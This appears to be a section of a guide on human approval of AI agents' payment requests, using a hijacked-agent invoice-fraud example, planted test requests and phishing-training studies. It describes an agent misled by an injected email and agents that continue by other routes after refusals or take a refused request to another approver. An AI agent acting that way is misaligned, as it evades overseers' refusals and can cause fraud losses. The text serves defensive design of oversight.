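
Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud this prevents, but we can calculate how much the benefit depends on the two people making different mistakes.

Suppose that each approver misses a share *p* of harmful requests, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

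If each misses 10% and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.5%

In that case, the second approver misses 55% of the harmful requests that got past the first. If the second always follows the first, both miss the same 10% of harmful requests, and requiring a second signature doesn't catch any more of them.

A 10% miss rate is also optimistic. The last column of this table uses the miss rate of the testers in Anthropic's study:

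| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 81% |
| 1 | 10% | 86% |

Two inattentive approvers are therefore little better than one, even if they decide independently. A second approver also adds wrong refusals. If each independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, almost 10% of those requests will be refused by at least one of them.

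The correlation is probably high when both people read the same screen, and higher still when the second knows that the first has already approved. The signers at Bybit shared one misleading display, and in Baltimore a colleague's earlier approval made the request more credible to later approvers. A company can lower the correlation by giving the two people different jobs. One could call the supplier while the other compares the payment with the contract, and neither would see the other's approval until both had finished. The company should still show refusals, because the second person needs that warning.

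### A second device is not a second source

Some companies send the approval request to the manager's phone, hoping a separate device will make it safer. Kodathala and colleagues tested this by comparing their full design, which shows a trusted card on the approver's phone, with a version that shows the same card on the computer where the agent runs. The results were identical in 137 of 140 comparisons in their scripted tests, and in every comparison on AgentDojo. The other three differed only because the phone version offered an "allow similar" option.

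The second device added no measurable benefit because the simulated attacker had taken over the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as accurate as the one on the phone. The team says this makes the two equally good "by construction". A phone could still help if an attacker took over the whole computer, which the experiments didn't test. The phone's signature also lets a third party verify later what the approver's device signed.

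For the Tarnbeck payment, though, even a perfectly secure phone would show the same €48,200 going to the same account, because both devices would display what the attacker supplied. Calling Tarnbeck, even from the agent's own computer, would give the manager a second source of information. When choosing a check, she can ask whether the person who wrote the email could also have supplied the answer.

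### What to do after a refusal

After a refusal, agents often look for another way to finish the task. This is useful when the agent can do the job without the access it was denied, but dangerous when the approver objected to the goal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new route respected the refusals.

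In an example from Salerno and colleagues, a user can forbid the agent to read a passwords file, or forbid any action that requires the password. For Tarnbeck, "don't pay account 7730" would be too narrow, because the attacker could send another account number. The manager should refuse any payment to a new account for this supplier until Tarnbeck confirms the change by phone. The payment software has to enforce that rule, since a hijacked agent can't be trusted to follow it.

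In the 2021 Baltimore fraud, a bank flagged a payment as fraudulent and returned the money. The attacker then asked the city to switch the supplier to a third bank, and this time the payment went through. Blocking all bank changes for that supplier pending a call could have stopped the second attempt.

An agent can take a refused request to another approver who doesn't know about the refusal. Each approver should therefore see every earlier refusal for the same goal, with the reason and the name of whoever refused. Software can find most of these refusals by matching the supplier, recipient or source document, even if the agent rewords the request.

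The company should also trace the text that prompted the request. The provenance record should lead to the email, and the company can then look for other agents or employees who received it and for other requests that relied on it. The company should restart the task with a fresh agent that hasn't read the email, because the original agent may keep following or believing it. Most refusals will have innocent causes, so it helps to let approvers mark a refusal as "wrong approach" or "suspicious" and to investigate only the suspicious ones.

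### The call to Tarnbeck

The finance manager puts the payment on hold, calls Tarnbeck on the phone number in the contract and asks the accounts department which account the November payment should go to. The clerk gives the account ending 2215 and says that Tarnbeck hasn't changed banks. The manager refuses the request, blocks new accounts for Tarnbeck and reports the email, and her company pays the invoice to the old account before Friday. She also tells the clerk about the email so that Tarnbeck can check its mailbox and warn its other customers.

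The call and the paperwork might take 15 minutes. If her time costs €60 an hour, that is €15. What the call is worth depends on how likely the fraud was:

value of the call = P(fraud) × amount × share not recovered × share of frauds the call catches

Suppose that she would otherwise have approved the payment, that the company would recover 58% of a stolen payment, and that a call exposes 90% of frauds. The 58% is the FBI's figure and, as a generous estimate, makes the call look less valuable. The 90% is a guess. If one in 200 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, the call is worth

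0.005 × €48,200 × 0.42 × 0.90 ≈ €91

This is about six times its cost. The call would break even if only one such request in about 1,200 were fraudulent.

The break-even point for a single payment of €900 is about one in 23, but a false account number can also divert every later payment until the real supplier asks for its money. The company should therefore base the decision on everything it expects to pay the supplier in that time, and call once when the details change instead of before each payment. A company with 200 changes a year would spend 50 hours, or €3,000, on these calls. On the same assumptions, the calls would pay for themselves if the company faced one fraud the size of the Tarnbeck payment every six years.

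## Testing approvers with planted requests

The finance manager stopped the Tarnbeck payment by holding it and calling the supplier. Her company can't tell from one case whether she always does this or whether her colleagues would. It can't tell from approval rates either. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, when harmful requests are rare, the rates are almost the same whether approvers catch all of them or none.

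A company can test whether approvers catch harmful requests by planting fake ones that look like they came from the agent but do nothing if someone approves them. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a fictional threat into the X-ray image of a harmless bag. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) lists three uses for it: training screeners, assessing them, and exposing them to threats they would otherwise rarely see. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites evidence that it improves screeners' vigilance.

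### How to run the test

1. Choose a harmful action that the approval should stop, and write down what a good approver would do about it.
2. Write versions of the request that show the same action but give different reasons. Add near misses, which are harmless requests that look unusual.
3. Give the requests to a colleague who doesn't know the answers but has plenty of time and every check that approvers may use. If the colleague can't tell which are harmful, fix the approval process before testing anyone.
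4. Have the approval software insert each request at a random time among a randomly chosen approver's real requests.
5. Make sure that approving a test has no effect.
6. Tell the approver about the test right after the decision, and record the result.

For a company that lets its agent request payments to new accounts, a set could look like this:

| Visible action | Agent's stated reason | Right answer |
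|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account that nobody has confirmed | The supplier has changed banks | Hold or refuse |
| The same payment | None | Hold or refuse |
| First payment to an account that an employee has confirmed | The supplier has changed banks | Approve |
| The same payment | None | Approve |

The difference in catch rate between the first two rows is the effect of the false reason, which none of the approval experiments measured. The last two rows are near misses, which test whether approvers check for the confirmation or just refuse any request with a new account.

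The false reasons in planted requests should be ones that fooled the agent in separate tests, because in a real attack the approver sees only the reasons that the agent believed. Including reasons the agent would have caught makes the approver's job look easier than it is.

The gateway can make a test harmless by storing an empty action behind the card, so approval executes nothing. As a second safeguard, the account on the card can belong to the company itself. Tests shouldn't count towards a lockout or change the supplier record, and the agent shouldn't learn of them, because it might act on the approver's answer. If the approver puts a test on hold, the software should immediately reveal that it is a test, before anyone calls a real supplier about a payment that doesn't exist.

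Frequent tests give quicker results, but they also make harmful requests more common and therefore easier to catch. If an approver reads 500 requests a month and one real request in 10,000 is harmful, planting one a month makes harmful requests about 20 times as common. This may well help the approver catch real attacks while the tests continue, as in airports. But the catch rate measured during the tests won't show how well the same person does after the tests stop.

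### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful tests refused or held ÷ all harmful tests | A lower rate when the agent gives a reason |
| False refusal rate | Near misses refused ÷ all near misses; separately, the same for routine requests | A rise after each round of tests |
| Decision time | Median time from opening a request to answering it | No extra time for complicated requests |
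| Change over a session | Catch rate for late tests minus the rate for early ones | A steady fall |
| Reporting share | Harmful tests reported as suspicious ÷ all harmful tests | Refusals that nobody reports |

The software has to choose each test's position in the session at random. Otherwise, tests late in the session will mostly reach people who work long sessions or answer quickly, and comparing early and late results will mix up fatigue with differences between people.

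An approver can raise the catch rate simply by becoming more suspicious. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If training raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% but also raises the false refusal rate from 10% to 25%, *d′* goes from 1.53 to 1.52. The approvers are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they refuse more requests of both kinds.

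### How many tests are enough

In Anthropic's study, 143 of 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a share *p* from *n* tests, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.136 and *n* = 1,053, this gives about 11.6% to 15.8%. Few companies will ever run that many tests.

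A perfect score on a small number of tests proves little. If an approver catches all 30 of 30 harmful tests, the highest miss rate *m* that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 9.5%

It takes 59 tests without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At one test a month, one approver would need about 25 years to complete 299.

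A company therefore has to pool results across approvers, but repeated tests of the same people are not independent. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who didn't. Most of this gap seems to come from lasting differences between people, since the click itself raised the chance of another by only an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

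The equivalent number of independent tests is the total number of tests divided by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of tests per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. Twenty approvers who each get one harmful test a month complete 240 in a year. If *r* is 0.1, those 240 are equivalent to about 114 independent tests, and a catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points instead of 6.

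Comparing two versions takes more tests. A company needs about 150 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in catch rate from 75% to 60% when the agent gives a false reason. Smaller companies could share a test set and combine their results.

### Does training help?

Companies commonly respond to a failed phishing test with training. The largest randomized studies suggest that this achieves very little.

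In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned the employees to four training groups and a control group. Those who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they were in the control group. The failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group.

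The choice of email affected failure rates far more than training did. The rates ranged from 1.8% for a password notice to 30.8% for a notice about vacation policy. A company without a control group could send emails that were easier to spot over time and mistake the falling failure rate for learning. The same could happen with planted approval requests, so the company should randomize their order.

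The training did so little partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though people who finish training may be more careful anyway. The hospital's mandatory annual course made no visible difference either, since employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

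ETH Zurich's 15-month study at a large Swiss company found email warnings effective, but its result for training was even less encouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees were sent to a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. The training page may have given employees a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

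A short warning above the suspicious email cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998 in groups of about equal size, and a more detailed warning did not do significantly better. This may overstate the effect, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, and employees could have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, the reduction compares very well with anything that training achieved.

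A follow-up at a company of similar size had a more positive result. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees. Among those who failed early enough to improve, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who got training. But a stern email with no lesson worked about as well (1.5%). The team concludes that the benefit came from the reminder, not the content. This could also explain the earlier result, because a reminder may not last when eight emails are spread over 15 months. Offering chocolate for correct reports changed nothing. Mandatory training showed no benefit for people who had failed twice, but that group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

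Later studies are mostly discouraging too. The field study by Rozema and Davis deliberately reproduced this research and found that training made no significant difference. An early poster from their project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), had announced that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. The main contrary result is in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organization with more than 1,300 employees. However, the whole workforce was trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

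None of these studies trained people to judge an agent's requests. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who recognized a risk in HAT-Lab said they would be more cautious afterwards, but nobody tested whether they were. For now, a company should expect planted requests to work as reminders and not count on the lesson that follows them.

### Whether staff report what they notice

The 15-month study's results on reporting were more encouraging. The company added a reporting button to its email program, and employees kept using it throughout. About 10% of reports of the simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Of all reported emails, 68% were malicious, or 79% counting spam. Software sorted most of the rest, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for the IT department to check by hand.

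Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun estimate that if an email campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it. That is plenty, but at the same rates, a single approver would have only an 8% to 25% chance of reporting a request. Reporting also depends on a small group of people. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for the others.

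The approval screen can make up for some of this by asking for a report with every refusal and letting people mark the request "suspicious" with one click. It should also let people report a request they have already approved. In the Swiss study, 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a simulated email reported it immediately, which would be early enough to stop a payment still in its waiting period.

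Telling people their report was correct may encourage them to report more. Employees who got this feedback reported more, but the comparison wasn't fully random because only those who had reported a malicious email could receive it.

### Spotting an approver who has stopped reviewing

Planted requests provide only occasional evidence about one person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that the job requires. They propose several ways to notice this. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and its proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

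| Proposal | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer for complex actions | Related research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Disagreement | The approver overrules the agent less often as time passes or complexity grows | Related research on doctors' alert fatigue |
| Evidence-seeking | The approver doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | None; new in the paper |
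| Planted errors, or "canaries" | The approver misses them | Airport screening; Anthropic's study used a planted command |
| The agent's style | Its messages become more confident or easier to skim as the approver tires | None; new in the paper |
| Audits | A second look at past decisions finds mistakes | Established in other fields |

Nobody appears to have tested whether the first three signs predict missed attacks on agent approvals. Review time is a doubtful guide on its own. In the volunteer experiment with four approval screens, people caught harmful requests most often with a screen that took less time to review than the full log. Whether approvers open the evidence looks like a more promising sign for payments, because a manager who never opens the source of a new account number can't have checked it. A company that runs planted tests could check this with little extra effort by comparing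 the catch rates of approvers who do and don't open the evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. People would also learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it. For an approver who misses a planted error, the paper suggests a break, a change of task or retraining.

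### Objections to drills

Employees may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The Swiss company had to cancel one test, an email posing as a message from the chief executive, because it caused internal confusion. But most of the 25 employees whom Lain, Jost and colleagues interviewed accepted the tests, and some were glad to have made their mistake on a harmless email. These employees had volunteered from about 200 invited, and their company had run such tests for years, so a company that is just starting can expect more resentment. Some interviewees had also misunderstood the tests and thought that the training page was IT protecting them from a real attack.

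Drills may also teach people to refuse legitimate work. This is a bigger problem for approvals than for email, because each wrong refusal stops a task. The best remedy is to include near misses, which are requests that look suspicious but should be approved. They reveal unnecessary refusals and show approvers when they are too cautious as well as too trusting. If false refusals keep rising, the company should stop the drills.

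The most serious objection is that drills shift the blame for a bad approval screen to the person reading it. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees failed at least one test in eight months, so disciplining everyone who failed would eventually have meant disciplining most of the staff. Each approver also gets far too few tests to be judged individually. An approver who catches nine of 12 harmful tests in a year has a measured catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

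A drill is fair if it meets these conditions:

- Approvers know that the company plants requests, though not when.
- The screen and the permitted checks give them enough information to find the right answer, and their workload leaves time to use it.
- Results don't affect pay, appraisal or discipline, and managers see only group figures.
- Every test ends with an explanation, and approvers can question it or ask to have their results left out.
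- The test doesn't deceive suppliers, customers or anyone else outside the company.

The hospital and company studies met some of these conditions. UC San Diego Health promised employees that the results would not affect their employment. The follow-up in Switzerland gave participants 60 days to withdraw their data, and 14 did.

Lain, Jost and colleagues also suggest announced drills, like modern fire drills. An approver would get a request labeled as an exercise and practice putting it on hold, finding the supplier's number in the contract and calling a colleague who plays the supplier. Such a drill can't measure a catch rate, because everyone knows the request is a test. But it deceives nobody, and it lets the approver practice the call, which a hidden test has to prevent.

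### When to redesign instead of retraining

Training makes sense when most approvers catch a test and a few miss it, or when people don't know the procedure. Other results point to a fault in the process:

| Test result | Change to make |
|---|---|
| A colleague with unlimited time can't find the right answer | Show where the values came from, or require a check outside the agent's channel |
| Most approvers miss the same request | Change the screen, or have software block the action |
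| The catch rate falls when the agent gives a false reason | Hide the reason until the approver has seen the facts |
| The catch rate falls during a session | Send fewer requests, or divide them among more people |
| Catch rate and false refusals rise together, with no gain in *d′* | Give approvers better evidence; more warnings will only add refusals |
| Approvers refuse harmful requests but don't report them | Make the report part of the refusal |

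After each redesign, the company should repeat the same planted requests with approvers who haven't seen them. It should decide beforehand what share of these requests approvers must catch for each type of action. If approvers still miss that target for payments to unconfirmed accounts after two redesigns, the company should stop letting anyone approve such payments.
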